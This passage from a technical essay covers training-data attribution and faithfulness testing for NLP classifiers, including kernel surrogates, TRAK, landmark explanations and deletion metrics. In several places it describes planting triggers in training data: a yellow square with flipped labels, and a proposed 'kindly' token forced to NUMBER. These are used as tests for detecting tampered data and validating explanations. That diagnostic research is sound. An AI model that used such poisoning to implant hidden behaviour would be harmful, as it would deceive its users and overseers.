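An existing network rarely meets the theorem's conditions, so Yeh and colleagues keep its lower layers and refit the last layer with the penalty, using the original network's outputs as targets instead of the labels. Each example's weight then depends on the small differences between its original and refitted probabilities, and no longer on its label.

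On an image classifier, refitting took about seven seconds and each explanation took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. The Pearson correlation between the original and reconstructed outputs was almost 1. However, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* that two unrelated classifiers can also have a correlation near 1 if both are nearly always right, since most of their outputs are close to 0 or 1. Most of the points in the plots by Yeh and colleagues are also near 0 or 1, but the fit is probably still good because they trained the new layer to match the old one.

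The method also helped find a cause of errors. A network mistook 12 of 181 antelope photographs for deer, and in all 12 cases the same four training images were among the strongest evidence against "antelope". Those images contained antelopes but were labelled as another animal in the picture. For text, Yeh and colleagues give only one example, from a recurrent network that classifies film reviews. The strongest evidence against its prediction of "negative" was a favourable review that described an unhappy character.

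*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that representer points depend only on the representation in the final layer, while influence functions use the whole model.

### The neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel includes every layer:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) lists the slopes of the score with respect to all the network's weights. Two sentences are similar if the same small changes to the weights would raise both scores. The slopes for the last layer's weights are the final features, so the representer-point kernel is one part of this larger sum.

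A first-order expansion links the kernel to training. Gradient descent on a training example x_t changes the weights θ by −ηχ_t∇f(x_t), where η is the learning rate and χ_t is the slope of the loss with respect to the score. The score of any other sentence x then changes by approximately

f(x; θ_t) − f(x; θ_{t−1}) ≈ ∇f(x)·(θ_t − θ_{t−1}) = −ηχ_t K(x, x_t)

Adding up all the steps of fine-tuning gives

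f(x; fine-tuned) ≈ f(x; pretrained) − η Σ_t χ_t K(x, x_t)

This is a weighted sum of similarities to the fine-tuning examples, plus the pretrained model's score, which no fine-tuning example can explain.

The formula requires two conditions, which *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) calls linearization and fixed features. Linearization means that the first-order expansion is accurate, and fixed features means that the gradients stay nearly the same throughout training. A toy model with two weights shows why the changes in the weights must be small. Let f(x) = abx, with *a* and *b* both starting at 1, so that f(1) is 1 and K(1, 1) is a² + b², or 2. If a training step on x = 1 raises both weights by 0.1, the kernel predicts a new score of 1.20, and the true score is 1.21. If the step raises both weights by 1, the kernel predicts 3, but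 the true score is 4, and K(1, 1) rises from 2 to 8.

Malladi and colleagues tested the conditions on RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT, using 14 tasks with only 16 or 64 training examples per class. They phrased each task as filling in a blank. For a film review, the model completed "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". This brings the task closer to what the model learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning has to change the model less. On tasks where the kernel's accuracy was 3 points below fine-tuning with such a prompt, the gap grew to as much as 16 points without it.

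| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 59.2% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Type of question (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

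The kernel reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's performance on 12 of the 14 tasks, but only eight of those 12 also met both conditions. Similar performance therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning worked like a kernel machine. The thresholds, which Malladi and colleagues chose by hand, are also lenient if the goal is explanation. A task passes the linearization test even if the first-order model recovers only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

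The worst result in the table is for question classification, on the same dataset that Croce and colleagues used for the KDA. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompt, which is just a blank and a colon in front of the question and gives little indication of what belongs in the blank. A better prompt might help, but someone who already has a fine-tuned question classifier can't change how it was trained.

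The kernel also depends on the optimiser. Language models are usually trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. Early in training, this amounts to using only the gradient's sign, and the matching kernel is ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)). This kernel is asymmetric, so it isn't a dot-product similarity. The theory also doesn't cover long training runs.

### Fitting a surrogate and measuring agreement

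Engel and colleagues don't assume that training followed the kernel formula. They compute the gradients of the finished network, treat the similarities as inputs to a linear classifier, and measure how well this surrogate agrees with the network. Their main kernel adds up the gradient similarities for all the classes *c* and normalises the result:

K(x, x′) = Σ_c ∇f_c(x)·∇f_c(x′) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(x′)‖)

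Here g(x) concatenates the gradients for all classes into one vector, and ‖g(x)‖ is its norm. A training example's contribution to class *c* is its weight times its similarity to the input, plus an equal share of the bias so that the contributions add up to the surrogate's logit.

Three measures show how closely the kernel machine matches the network. The first, Kendall's τ, compares how the two models rank the test inputs by the probability of the correct class. A τ of 0.8 means that the models put 90% of all pairs of inputs in the same order. The second measure is the difference in accuracy. The third is the number of inputs that both models misclassify in the same way, divided by the number that at least one of them misclassifies.

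For language, they fine-tuned BERT-base four times on CoLA, a dataset of sentences that are either grammatical or not. The network's accuracy was 83.4%, and the surrogates compare with it as follows:

| Kernel | Kendall's τ | Difference in accuracy, in points | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients of all layers, normalised | 0.81 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| The same, with random projection | 0.80 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
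| Gradient of the summed logits, with random projection | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Features from several layers | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Features from the last layer | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |
| Gradients of all layers, not normalised | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |

Another table in the same paper gives the first kernel a τ of 0.78. Every surrogate's accuracy is within 0.6 points of the network's, so accuracy is almost no help in identifying which one imitates the network best.

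The other two measures rank the kernels differently. The normalised gradient kernel ranks the inputs most like the network does, while the last-layer kernel has one of the lowest values of τ but shares the most errors with the network. If a surrogate makes as many errors as the network, a shared-error rate of 0.67 means that it correctly classifies about 20% of the sentences the network gets wrong. Its evidence for those sentences supports a different answer, so it can't explain the network's mistake. At 0.91, this happens for only about 5% of the errors. People often want an explanation because the network made a mistake, so I would give the shared-error rate more weight than Engel and colleagues do when they recommend the gradient kernel.

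The last-layer kernel did much worse than the normalised gradient kernel in a test where the training data responsible for a prediction were known. Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and changed their labels, so that the network learned to mislabel any image with the square. They then flagged a test image as tampered with if at least three of its five most similar training images were. With the normalised gradient kernel, 99.99% of the flags were right and no tampered image was missed. With the last-layer kernel, fewer than 2% of the flags were right. The last layer may discard information about how the network reached a class, so its kernel can be good at predicting the network's output but bad at finding the training data responsible.

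Random projection makes the gradient kernel practical to compute. It multiplies each gradient, which has one entry per weight in the network, by a random matrix to produce a vector of 10,240 numbers. The dot products between these vectors are nearly the same as those between the original gradients. For BERT, this cut the computation from 1,200 hours on a graphics card to 22 minutes, while τ fell only from 0.81 to 0.80.

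Engel and colleagues warn that explaining a surrogate's prediction with only the top few training examples can mislead. They never saw a few examples dominate the score, and even the highest contributions were small compared with the combined weight of all the others. The CoLA surrogate spreads its score over 9,515 training sentences, whereas a KDA spreads it over at most 500 landmarks.

### TRAK and the effect of retraining

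Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use the same projected gradients to predict how the network's output would change if someone removed examples from the training data and trained it again. They approximate the network by a logistic regression on the projected gradients φ(x), for which statisticians already had a formula for the effect of leaving out one example. In simplified form, the score of training example *i* is

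φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(x_i) × (1 − p_i)

Φ is the table of projected gradients for all the training examples, and p_i is the probability the network assigns to the correct class of example *i*. As with representer points, examples with p_i close to 1 get little weight. The inverse in the middle corrects for repetition. If the training set consisted of ten copies of one example, each copy would get a tenth of the score a single copy would get. TRAK averages these scores over several networks, each trained on a random part of the data, and sets small scores to zero.

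Park and colleagues set the small scores to zero because earlier research found that a prediction often depends on only a few training examples. This need not conflict with Engel and colleagues' findings, because their method measures how much each example contributes to the surrogate's score, not what would happen if the example were removed. A hundred similar questions can each contribute to the score, although removing any one would change little because the other 99 remain.

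To test TRAK, Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training set and trained five networks on each. They checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each half predicted the networks' outputs. On a BERT model that judges whether a sentence answers a question, TRAK did about as well as a method that requires training thousands of networks and was at least 100 times faster.

One test question was "What genre of music is Lindisfarne classified as?", paired with a sentence that calls Lindisfarne a folk-rock group. The most helpful training example asked about the genre of music at a nightclub. The most harmful one asked which genre Madonna started out in, and its sentence said she began as a disco diva. That sentence is labeled as not answering the question, which is debatable. If the label is wrong, TRAK's explanation also reveals an error in the training data.

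Averaging over newly trained networks is a drawback when explaining an existing model, because the scores then reflect the training procedure more than that particular model. Park and colleagues allow checkpoints from a single training run to be used instead, which takes less compute.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) identifies a risk in the random projection. Reducing the gradients from *d* numbers to *k* shrinks an example's influence on itself in proportion to k/d, but shrinks the upper limit on its influence on an unrelated input only in proportion to √(k/d). When k/d is 1/100, these factors are 1/100 and 1/10. If *k* is too small, TRAK may fail to distinguish influential examples from unrelated ones. The BERT result above is reassuring about the surrogate, but it doesn't show whether TRAK avoids this problem, because TRAK also inverts a matrix of projected gradients.

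### Larger language models

All these methods need a gradient for every training example, which takes roughly as much computation as one more pass over the training data. That is manageable for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but for a billion pretraining documents, the projected gradients alone would fill about 41 terabytes, at 10,240 four-byte numbers per document.

Using a smaller model could reduce computation. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which uses the TRAK formula, argues that training data has a consistent influence on models of different sizes. If this holds for a given pair of models, scores from the small one could help pick candidate examples for the large one. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) extends kernel surrogates from single examples to tasks.

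Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, turn the question around and ask how the training data would be affected if the model had trained on its own output. They adjust the model slightly towards a generated text and slightly away from it, then measure how the loss on each training sample changes. They report better results than earlier methods on influence metrics. The method doesn't fit a surrogate, but a first-order expansion shows that it is closely related to one. For a small step of size η in each direction, the difference between the two losses on a sample z is approximately

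2η ∇L(z)·∇L(generated text)

This is the neural tangent kernel with gradients of the loss instead of the score. It needs no stored gradients, but it requires running the altered models on all the candidate samples for each new text.

### A procedure for one fine-tuned model

Suppose someone has a BERT model fine-tuned to classify questions and wants to know why it labels "What year did Oklahoma become a state?" as NUMBER. They could proceed like this:

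1. Choose the kernel. Projected gradients seem best for finding the training data behind a behaviour, and last-layer features for imitating the network's answers. Both are cheap enough to try.
2. Fit the surrogate's weights on the training set without changing the network. It is worth trying both the true labels and the network's outputs as targets. On BERT, Engel and colleagues got a τ of 0.81 with the labels and 0.50 with the outputs for the same kernel, but on an image classifier one of their kernels did better with the outputs.
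3. Compare the surrogate with the network on questions that neither has seen. Check the ranking and the predicted class, and check separately the questions that the network gets wrong.
4. List the training questions with the largest contributions, whatever their labels, and give the total for all the others.
5. Run LRP on the original network, starting from the NUMBER logit, to get the relevance of each token.

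The surrogate's explanation might cite the *Jaws* question while LRP highlights "year". The two findings are consistent, but they come from different models, and nothing in the calculation connects them.

Representer points can be connected more closely to LRP. Yeh and colleagues show that the gradient of the logit with respect to the input splits into one part per training example, and they draw a separate heatmap for each. LRP can be split in the same way. For training example *i*, it starts from a relevance of α_i h_d(x_i) h_d(x) for each final feature *d* and continues down to the tokens. Summing over the training examples gives the ordinary token relevance for the refitted network. This follows from the formulas and is not a published experiment. The split would show which words of the Oklahoma question account for the *Jaws* question's contribution.

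### When the surrogate and the network disagree

If the surrogate predicts ENTITY and the network predicts NUMBER, the surrogate's examples explain an answer the network didn't give. The program should then report that it has no example, much as a KDA outputs "I don't know why". The token relevance is unaffected, because LRP ran on the network itself.

The two models can also agree on the class but differ on the score. If the network's logit is 3.0 and the surrogate's contributions add up to 1.8, the explanation should report the missing 1.2. Even a τ of 1 doesn't rule out this gap, because it only means the two models rank the inputs in the same order.

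Cases where the models' predictions match but their explanations differ are harder. Suppose the surrogate's explanation consists mostly of questions about American states, while LRP gives nearly all the relevance to "year". One can replace "Oklahoma" with "Dorothy" and run both models again. If the surrogate's score drops and the network's doesn't, the surrogate was relying on something that the network didn't use, and its examples are misleading. Such replacements should keep the sentence close to ordinary language, because agreement on normal inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on strange ones. Engel and colleagues found that kernel classifiers built from a network's gradients were much easier to fool with deliberately altered images than the network itself.

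If the disagreements are concentrated in one class or one type of question, a good average hides the problem. It would be better to try another kernel, or to drop example-based explanations for that class or question type, than to keep using the surrogate there.

### The other "kernel" in Kernel SHAP and LIME

LIME and Kernel SHAP also fit a simple model to a network. They delete random sets of words from the sentence, run the network on each altered version, and fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from which words remain. The "kernel" is the weight each altered version gets in this fit, not a similarity to training examples. LIME gives more weight to versions closer to the original sentence. Kernel SHAP chooses the weights so that the linear model's coefficients estimate Shapley values. For a seven-word question, it gives a version with one word missing ten times the weight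 of a version with four words missing. In both methods, the coefficients score the words themselves, so the methods are alternatives to LRP in the fifth step of the procedure, but they can't be used to cite a training example.

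## Testing whether the explanation is right

To test its landmark explanations, the Tor Vergata group asked annotators to rate how convincing each one was. The annotators read explanations of both correct and incorrect predictions, without knowing which were which. A good explanation should make them trust a correct prediction and doubt an incorrect one.

### Information gain

In the 2018 workshop paper, Croce and colleagues gave the annotators five labels and assigned each a probability that the prediction was right: 0.95 for "very good", 0.8 for "good", 0.5 for "weak", 0.2 for "bad" and 0.05 for "incoherent". The annotators knew that half the predictions were wrong, so the probability before reading an explanation was 0.5. A useful explanation raises this probability when the prediction is right and lowers it when the prediction is wrong, while a misleading one does the opposite.

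To measure the movement in bits, the group used a formula that Igor Kononenko and Ivan Bratko published in 1991. Let p be the probability of the truth before the explanation (that the prediction is right, if it is, or wrong, if it isn't), and let p′ be the probability afterwards:

I = log₂(p′ / p) if p′ is at least as high as p

I = −log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p)) if p′ is lower

"Very good" therefore earns 0.93 bits for a right prediction and costs 0.93 bits for a wrong one. "Good" earns or costs 0.68 bits, and "weak" changes nothing. The final score is the average gain over all N explanations, divided by the entropy E of the collection:

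I_r = (1/E) × (1/N) × Σ I(j)

The entropy measures the uncertainty about whether a prediction from the collection is right. It is 1 bit when half the predictions are right, but here the highest possible score is 0.93.

Three annotators judged 300 explanations of question types, 100 for each template. Two annotators judged 692 explanations of robot commands. Rossini and colleagues later added the Italian commands:

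| Template | Questions | Commands, English | Commands, Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton | 0.548 | 0.669 | 0.561 |
| Conjunctive | 0.514 | 0.662 | 0.632 |
| Contrastive | 0.576 | 0.667 | 0.651 |

Croce and colleagues conclude that the explanations gave readers over half the information they needed on the questions and about two thirds on the commands. The score combines how often the annotators were right with how strong their labels were. A score of 0.548 could come from annotators who always used the two strongest labels and were right 80% of the time, or who used only "good" and "bad" and were right 90% of the time.

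The annotators agreed fairly well. Their weighted kappa was 0.677 on the questions and 0.783 on the commands, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Weighted kappa counts near misses, such as "good" and "very good", as partial agreement.

The Italian scores aren't on the same scale as the English ones. A single annotator judged 144 explanations of right predictions and 48 of wrong ones, so the starting probability of a right prediction was 0.75, but "weak" still stood for 0.5. The formula therefore subtracts one bit for "weak" when the prediction is right and adds one bit when it is wrong. An annotator who learned nothing and answered "weak" every time would score −0.62 instead of 0. "Good" adds only 0.09 bits for a right prediction, compared with 0.68 on a balanced set. Rossini and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance penalises good explanations of right predictions.

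### Audit accuracy

In 2019, Croce and colleagues switched to a simpler measure. An annotator who chooses "very good" or "good" accepts the prediction, and one who chooses "uncertain", "bad" or "incoherent" rejects it. Then

audit accuracy = (right predictions accepted + wrong predictions rejected) / all explanations

Three annotators, none of them native English speakers, each judged 300 explanations of question types. One had no technical knowledge, one was a graduate student in natural language processing, and one was an expert. The two annotators for the robot commands had at least graduate-level knowledge of the field and judged about 700 explanations. The paper reports agreement between annotators of 0.82 on the questions and 0.89 on the commands. It also reports how strongly the decision to accept and the label itself each correlate with whether the prediction was right, on a scale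 from −1 to 1.

| Task and template | Audit accuracy | Correlation, decision to accept | Correlation, label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, singleton | 89.3% | 0.789 | 0.761 |
| Questions, conjunctive | 84.7% | 0.694 | 0.712 |
| Questions, contrastive | 86.3% | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| Commands, singleton | 91.6% | 0.833 | 0.801 |
| Commands, conjunctive | 93.4% | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Commands, contrastive | 88.4% | 0.773 | 0.787 |

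The first correlation provides almost no information beyond the audit accuracy, because on a balanced set it is roughly twice the accuracy minus one. For the first row, this gives 0.786.

No template is clearly best. The singleton template has the highest audit accuracy on the questions and the conjunctive template has the highest on the English commands, while the contrastive template has the highest information gain on the questions and the Italian commands. The differences are also small. The three audit accuracies on the questions correspond to 268, 254 and 259 correct decisions out of 300, so the best and worst templates differ by only 14 decisions, or fewer than five per annotator.

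Croce and colleagues suggest that human judgments like these may even improve the accuracy of the whole application. An audit accuracy of 89.3% sounds high enough for that, but the classifier itself is right 93.6% of the time, so a reader who accepted everything would do better. Of the 500 test questions, the classifier gets 468 right and 32 wrong. If a reader misjudges 10.7% of each group, they will reject about 50 right predictions and 29 wrong ones, so nearly two thirds of the rejections will be mistakes. The explanations could still be useful for choosing which predictions to check, because about 99% of the accepted ones would be right. (Readers who knew that most predictions were right would probably also reject fewer of them.)

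The instructions for negative explanations also told annotators to rate "it does not recall this landmark" highly if the landmark didn't resemble the question. But a landmark needs some resemblance to the question to get negative relevance. The annotators therefore gave the best ratings to the explanations whose wording matched the computation least.

### Where the wrong predictions came from

For each template, half of the question explanations (50) concern wrong predictions. The classifier made only 32 errors on the test questions in 2019 and about 37 in 2018, when its accuracy was 92.6%. Neither paper explains how 50 explanations came from so few errors.

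The group probably counted statements instead of predictions. When the classifier labels an ENTITY question NUMBER, the label implies two false statements, that the question asks for a NUMBER and that it doesn't ask for an ENTITY, so 32 errors can produce 64 false statements. The charts in the 2019 paper do show acceptances and rejections separately, and Rossini and colleagues describe the sample of English commands as balanced among true and false statements of both kinds.

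For the commands, the counts don't quite match even if every error was explained with all three templates. An accuracy of 96.1% on 1,300 phrases means about 51 errors, which would yield 153 explanations of false acceptances. There should be 173, a quarter of the 692 explanations. The other 20 or so may have come from the development data. In the Italian study, the classifier made about eight errors on the test set. With two false statements per error and three templates, that would make exactly 48 explanations, the number in the study.

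The samples contain far fewer independent errors than explanations. An annotator who notices that the classifier has mislabelled a question will probably reject every explanation of that label, whatever the template. A new study could collect more errors by using ten-fold cross-validation, which would test each of the 5,952 questions once. At a similar accuracy, that would give roughly 400 errors.

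### What readers know without the explanation

Someone who reads that "Mexican pesos are worth what in U.S. dollars?" asks for a DESCRIPTION can see that the label is wrong before reading the analogy. Croce and colleagues asked the annotators to judge only how much the explanation made them trust the prediction, but people can't easily ignore an answer they already know. None of the three studies measured how well the annotators would do with just the question and the label. If they got 89% right that way, the singleton explanations would have added nothing.

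Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) raise a deeper objection in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They argue that human judgment measures plausibility and can't measure faithfulness, because people could recognise a faithful explanation only if they already understood the model, in which case they wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation that helps users perform better isn't necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help users make better decisions, even though it would have nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction.

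They also object to using the correct labels as a standard, because an explanation should reflect the model's reasons for its wrong predictions too. Information gain and audit accuracy both depend on human judgment and on the correct labels. By their criteria, the numbers in the two tables are evidence that the explanations are plausible and perhaps useful, but not that they are faithful.

A plausible explanation may be enough for a household robot, but it could do harm when the stakes are higher. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction of whether someone will reoffend, along with an explanation. An explanation that convinces the judge but doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction may be worse than none.

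Explanations from a kernel-based deep architecture (KDA) still need testing, even though Rossini and colleagues claim that the design itself enforces full adherence between explanation and decision. Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to test "inherently interpretable" models in the same way as any others. In a KDA, one obvious possible source of mismatch is that the network uses 500 similarities while the written explanation uses one or two.

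A landmark version of the punctuation example would replace layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) with a random choice among the landmarks that have the predicted label. The random landmark has the same answer type as the question when the prediction is right, so the analogy makes some sense, but a different type when the prediction is wrong, so the analogy usually looks odd. Audit accuracy could therefore be well above 50% even if the explanations used nothing from the trained network except its predicted label.

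### Is the landmark just the most similar example?

Neither the two conference papers nor the Italian study compare LRP's choice with a random landmark of the same class or with the most similar one. Croce and colleagues do address the concern. The dog and wife questions discussed earlier are one of four pairs with which they argue that text similarity alone doesn't determine the landmark:

| Questions | Labels | Similarity of the questions | Landmarks | Similarity of the landmarks |
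|---|---|---|---|---|
| The names of FDR's dog and J.F.K.'s wife | ENTITY, HUMAN | 0.97 | The names of David Letterman's dog and Darth Vader's son | 0.49 |
| The Ohio state bird, the pH scale | both ENTITY | 0.90 | The name of David Letterman's dog, viscosity | 0.61 |
| The first satellite in space, the first American to walk in space | ENTITY, HUMAN | 0.83 | The first TV set with a remote control, an actress in *Silence of the Lambs* | 0.61 |
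| The last year the Chicago Cubs won the World Series, the average speed of horses at the Kentucky Derby | both NUMBER | 0.73 | The year of *Jaws*, the average salary of a restaurant manager | 0.31 |

The bird and baseball rows are the most informative because their questions share a label, so the consistency filter doesn't force their landmarks to differ.

But the table compares questions with questions and landmarks with landmarks. It doesn't give the similarity between a question and its own landmark, which is the number that matters here. If the kernel is normalised, every landmark in the table could have a similarity above 0.9 to its question without contradicting the published values. The horse question and the salary question, for example, both ask for an average, so they may well be similar. A program that looked up the most similar landmark with the right label could have made all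 the same choices.

Counting how often LRP and this lookup select the same landmark, as suggested earlier, would be easy because the similarities are already the network's input.

Croce and colleagues treat the different landmarks as a strength, but by one common standard the difference would be a weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume that when a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, its reasoning is similar too. On that assumption, the explanations should be similar. The kernel value between the bird and pH scale examples is 0.90, and they have the same label, but they get different landmarks.

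I agree with Croce and colleagues on this example, since a bird and a chemical scale have little in common for a human reader. Paraphrases would make a fairer test. "What is the capital of Zimbabwe?" and "Which city is Zimbabwe's capital?" should get the same landmark, or at least landmarks of the same kind.

### A test plan for landmarks

The deletion test on landmarks sets one similarity to zero and records how far the logit falls, so it needs no new kernel values. Testing every landmark on every test question takes 250,000 reruns. The question classifier in the explanation studies had only one hidden layer, so each rerun takes about half a million multiplications, and a modern computer could finish them all in minutes.

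The tester then compares each fall with the landmark's relevance. Large differences would show that hidden units switched on or off, and that relevance is a poor guide to what the network does without that landmark. Deleting the top five landmarks together is also useful, because a larger change is more likely to switch units.

The tester could instead fit a regression on the training questions that predicts each similarity from the other 499, then replace the tested landmark's real similarity with the predicted one. This avoids similarities that no real question could produce. The fall in the logit then measures how much the landmark adds beyond the others. Near-duplicate landmarks will add almost nothing on their own, so the tester needs to delete them as a group.

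To find out whether LRP helps readers, one could show different annotators different versions of the same explanations:

| What the annotator sees besides the question and label | What it would mean if the annotators did as well as with LRP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | They relied on their own knowledge |
| A random landmark with the predicted label | Any example of the class is enough |
| The most similar landmark with the predicted label | The kernel is enough, and LRP isn't needed |

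Such a study has to be fairly large. Distinguishing 90% audit accuracy from 85% takes nearly 700 separate explanations per version, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The published studies of questions had 100 per template. The 400 or so errors from cross-validation would be enough.

The deletion test should include the same alternatives. Deleting the landmark LRP selects should lower the logit more than deleting the most similar one, because LRP takes the network's slopes into account. A smaller or equal drop would be a bad sign for LRP.

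Redrawing the landmarks and training again would show how much an explanation depends on chance. Two random sets of 500 landmarks from 5,452 questions have only about 46 in common, so a landmark cited in the first explanation is usually missing from the second set. The comparison therefore has to be by type of question, for instance whether both landmarks are questions about a year. Keeping the landmarks and changing only the network's random starting weights is also worthwhile, because the explanations can then be compared directly.

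Some researchers would call a method unfaithful if it gave different explanations for two networks with the same predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg attribute this judgment to the assumption that models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. That assumption seems too strict for a KDA, because networks with different landmarks receive different inputs and may compute their answers differently. Still, users should know if a new random draw of landmarks would probably have changed the explanation they read.

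The randomisation test described earlier would replace the trained weights above the Nyström layer with random numbers, keeping the original predicted labels. If the same landmarks appear, they came from the kernel and the filter. If different landmarks appear, that proves little, because noise can pass this test too. Showing annotators the random network's explanations would be more informative. If a fifth of the landmarks have the predicted label, five landmarks picked at random include at least one with that label 67% of the time. So even the random network would produce a fluent explanation for about two thirds of the questions, and some of these would probably be convincing.

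The tests so far don't have a known right answer. Planting a reason in the training data creates one, much like the yellow square that Engel and colleagues added to images. Suppose someone adds "kindly" to 2% of the training questions and labels all of those NUMBER. About ten of the 500 landmarks will then contain "kindly". If the trained network labels "Kindly, what is the capital of Zimbabwe?" NUMBER but still labels the original question LOCATION, the added word must be responsible. LRP should pick a landmark that contains "kindly", and a word-level explanation should give that word the most relevance. This test needs no human judgment, and the most similar landmark can again serve as a baseline.

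### Why deleting words is harder

When a word is deleted, the score may fall because the word mattered or because the remaining sentence is odd, as described at the start. Two standard measures still use word deletion. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score after removing the most relevant words, and *sufficiency* is the difference between the original score and the score for those words alone. Suppose the probability of NUMBER is 0.90 for the Oklahoma question, 0.30 without "what" and "year", and 0.85 for just "what year". Comprehensiveness is then 0.60, where higher is better, and sufficiency is 0.05, where lower is better. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, such tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse.

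Researchers still delete tokens in 2026, but they differ on what to replace them with. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* replaces token vectors with zeros. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence markers. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, replaces words with padding tokens. It deletes tokens in at most 20 groups, so each test takes no more than 21 runs of the model.

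How the tester alters the inputs can change the test's outcome. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) evaluates explanations on six language models and warns that results are comparable only if the inputs are altered in the same way. Many programs insert a replacement token to keep the text the same length, but the model may never have seen that token in such a place.

This makes it hard to rank new methods by their published scores. The attribution-graph method beat the methods it builds on in all 40 comparisons on two question-answering datasets and in another 40 on mathematics problems, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports the best result on all five of its classical deletion measures. Each paper selected the methods it compared against, so these results don't show which of the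 two new methods is better.

The attribution-graph paper and the HETA paper both describe a score based on the area under the curve of the model's probability as the most relevant parts are removed, but they interpret it in opposite ways. The attribution-graph paper treats a lower area as better, which makes sense because a good ranking should lower the probability quickly. The HETA paper treats a higher value as better, so it may be using a different version of the measure than the one it describes.

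Comparing scores between models is also risky. A common score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall in a model's output as words are removed. If one model relies on a single word and another spreads its evidence over the whole sentence, even a perfect ranking will get a lower AOPC on the second model. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on the model, and rescales each score between those limits. A comparison between a KDA and a transformer would need this correction. Finding the limits takes a lot of computation for long texts, but a program can try all 128 versions of a seven-word question, with each word either kept or removed.

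### Softer deletions, and their bias

Some evaluations delete words at random, with probabilities that depend on the explanation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) analyses two such measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Each word has a score s between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps a word's vector with probability s and otherwise sets it to zero. Soft-NC keeps it with probability 1 − s, so words with high scores are usually removed.

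The program then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change, using the Hellinger distance:

H = (1/√2) × √( Σ (√p_i − √p′_i)² )

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and p_i and p′_i are the probabilities of token *i* before and after. H is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if they don't overlap at all. With D₀ as the distance after setting every word to zero, the measures are

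Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D_keep) / D₀

Soft-NC = D_remove / D₀

D_keep is the distance when the program tends to keep the words with high scores, and D_remove is the distance when it tends to remove them. If D₀ is 0.8, D_keep is 0.2, and D_remove is 0.6, then both measures are 0.75. Higher values are better for both.

Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC just by giving every word a high score. If a method scores every word 0.99, Soft-NS keeps nearly the whole sentence, so the output hardly changes, and Soft-NC removes nearly the whole sentence, so the output changes a lot. Both count as excellent results, even though the method doesn't distinguish between any two words.

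Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π:

(1/m) × Σ s_i^α = π

where m is the number of words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The second list is just the square of the first, but the first method keeps 1.8 words on average and the second only 1.26. With π at 0.42, α is 2 for the first method and 1 for the second, and the two become identical. The method that gave everything 0.99 now gives everything 0.42, which amounts to deleting words at random.

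Huang and Chan repeat the measurement for many values of π. On Llama and Mistral models, their own method, Grad-ELLM, did well on the corrected Soft-NC, but no method dominated on the corrected Soft-NS. A method can be good at finding all the words that matter without being good at finding a few words that suffice, so it seems sensible to report both scores.

The correction makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't make the inputs natural. In Huang and Chan's formula, each random draw either keeps a word's whole vector or sets it to zero, so the model still receives sentences with words blanked out. LRP scores also need converting before they can be used, because they can be negative or greater than 1. Setting negative relevance to zero would treat a word that counted against the class as if it had no effect.

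Huang and Chan run their tests both with the attention weights recomputed after each change and with the weights fixed at their original values. Some LRP rules treat attention weights as constants, so they should have an advantage when the test fixes the weights. Recomputing the weights is closer to what happens when someone actually changes a sentence, while fixing them isolates the effect of the deleted words' content.

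For short questions, a tester can avoid most of these problems by rewriting the question. Changing "Oklahoma" to "Kentucky" should hardly affect the NUMBER score if LRP gives "Oklahoma" no relevance. Changing "what year" to "how" gives "How did Oklahoma become a state?", a normal question with a different type of answer, so the NUMBER score should fall sharply. For larger tests, a language model can suggest replacements. ReAGent, a method Huang and Chan discuss, already uses RoBERTa this way, which requires extra computation.

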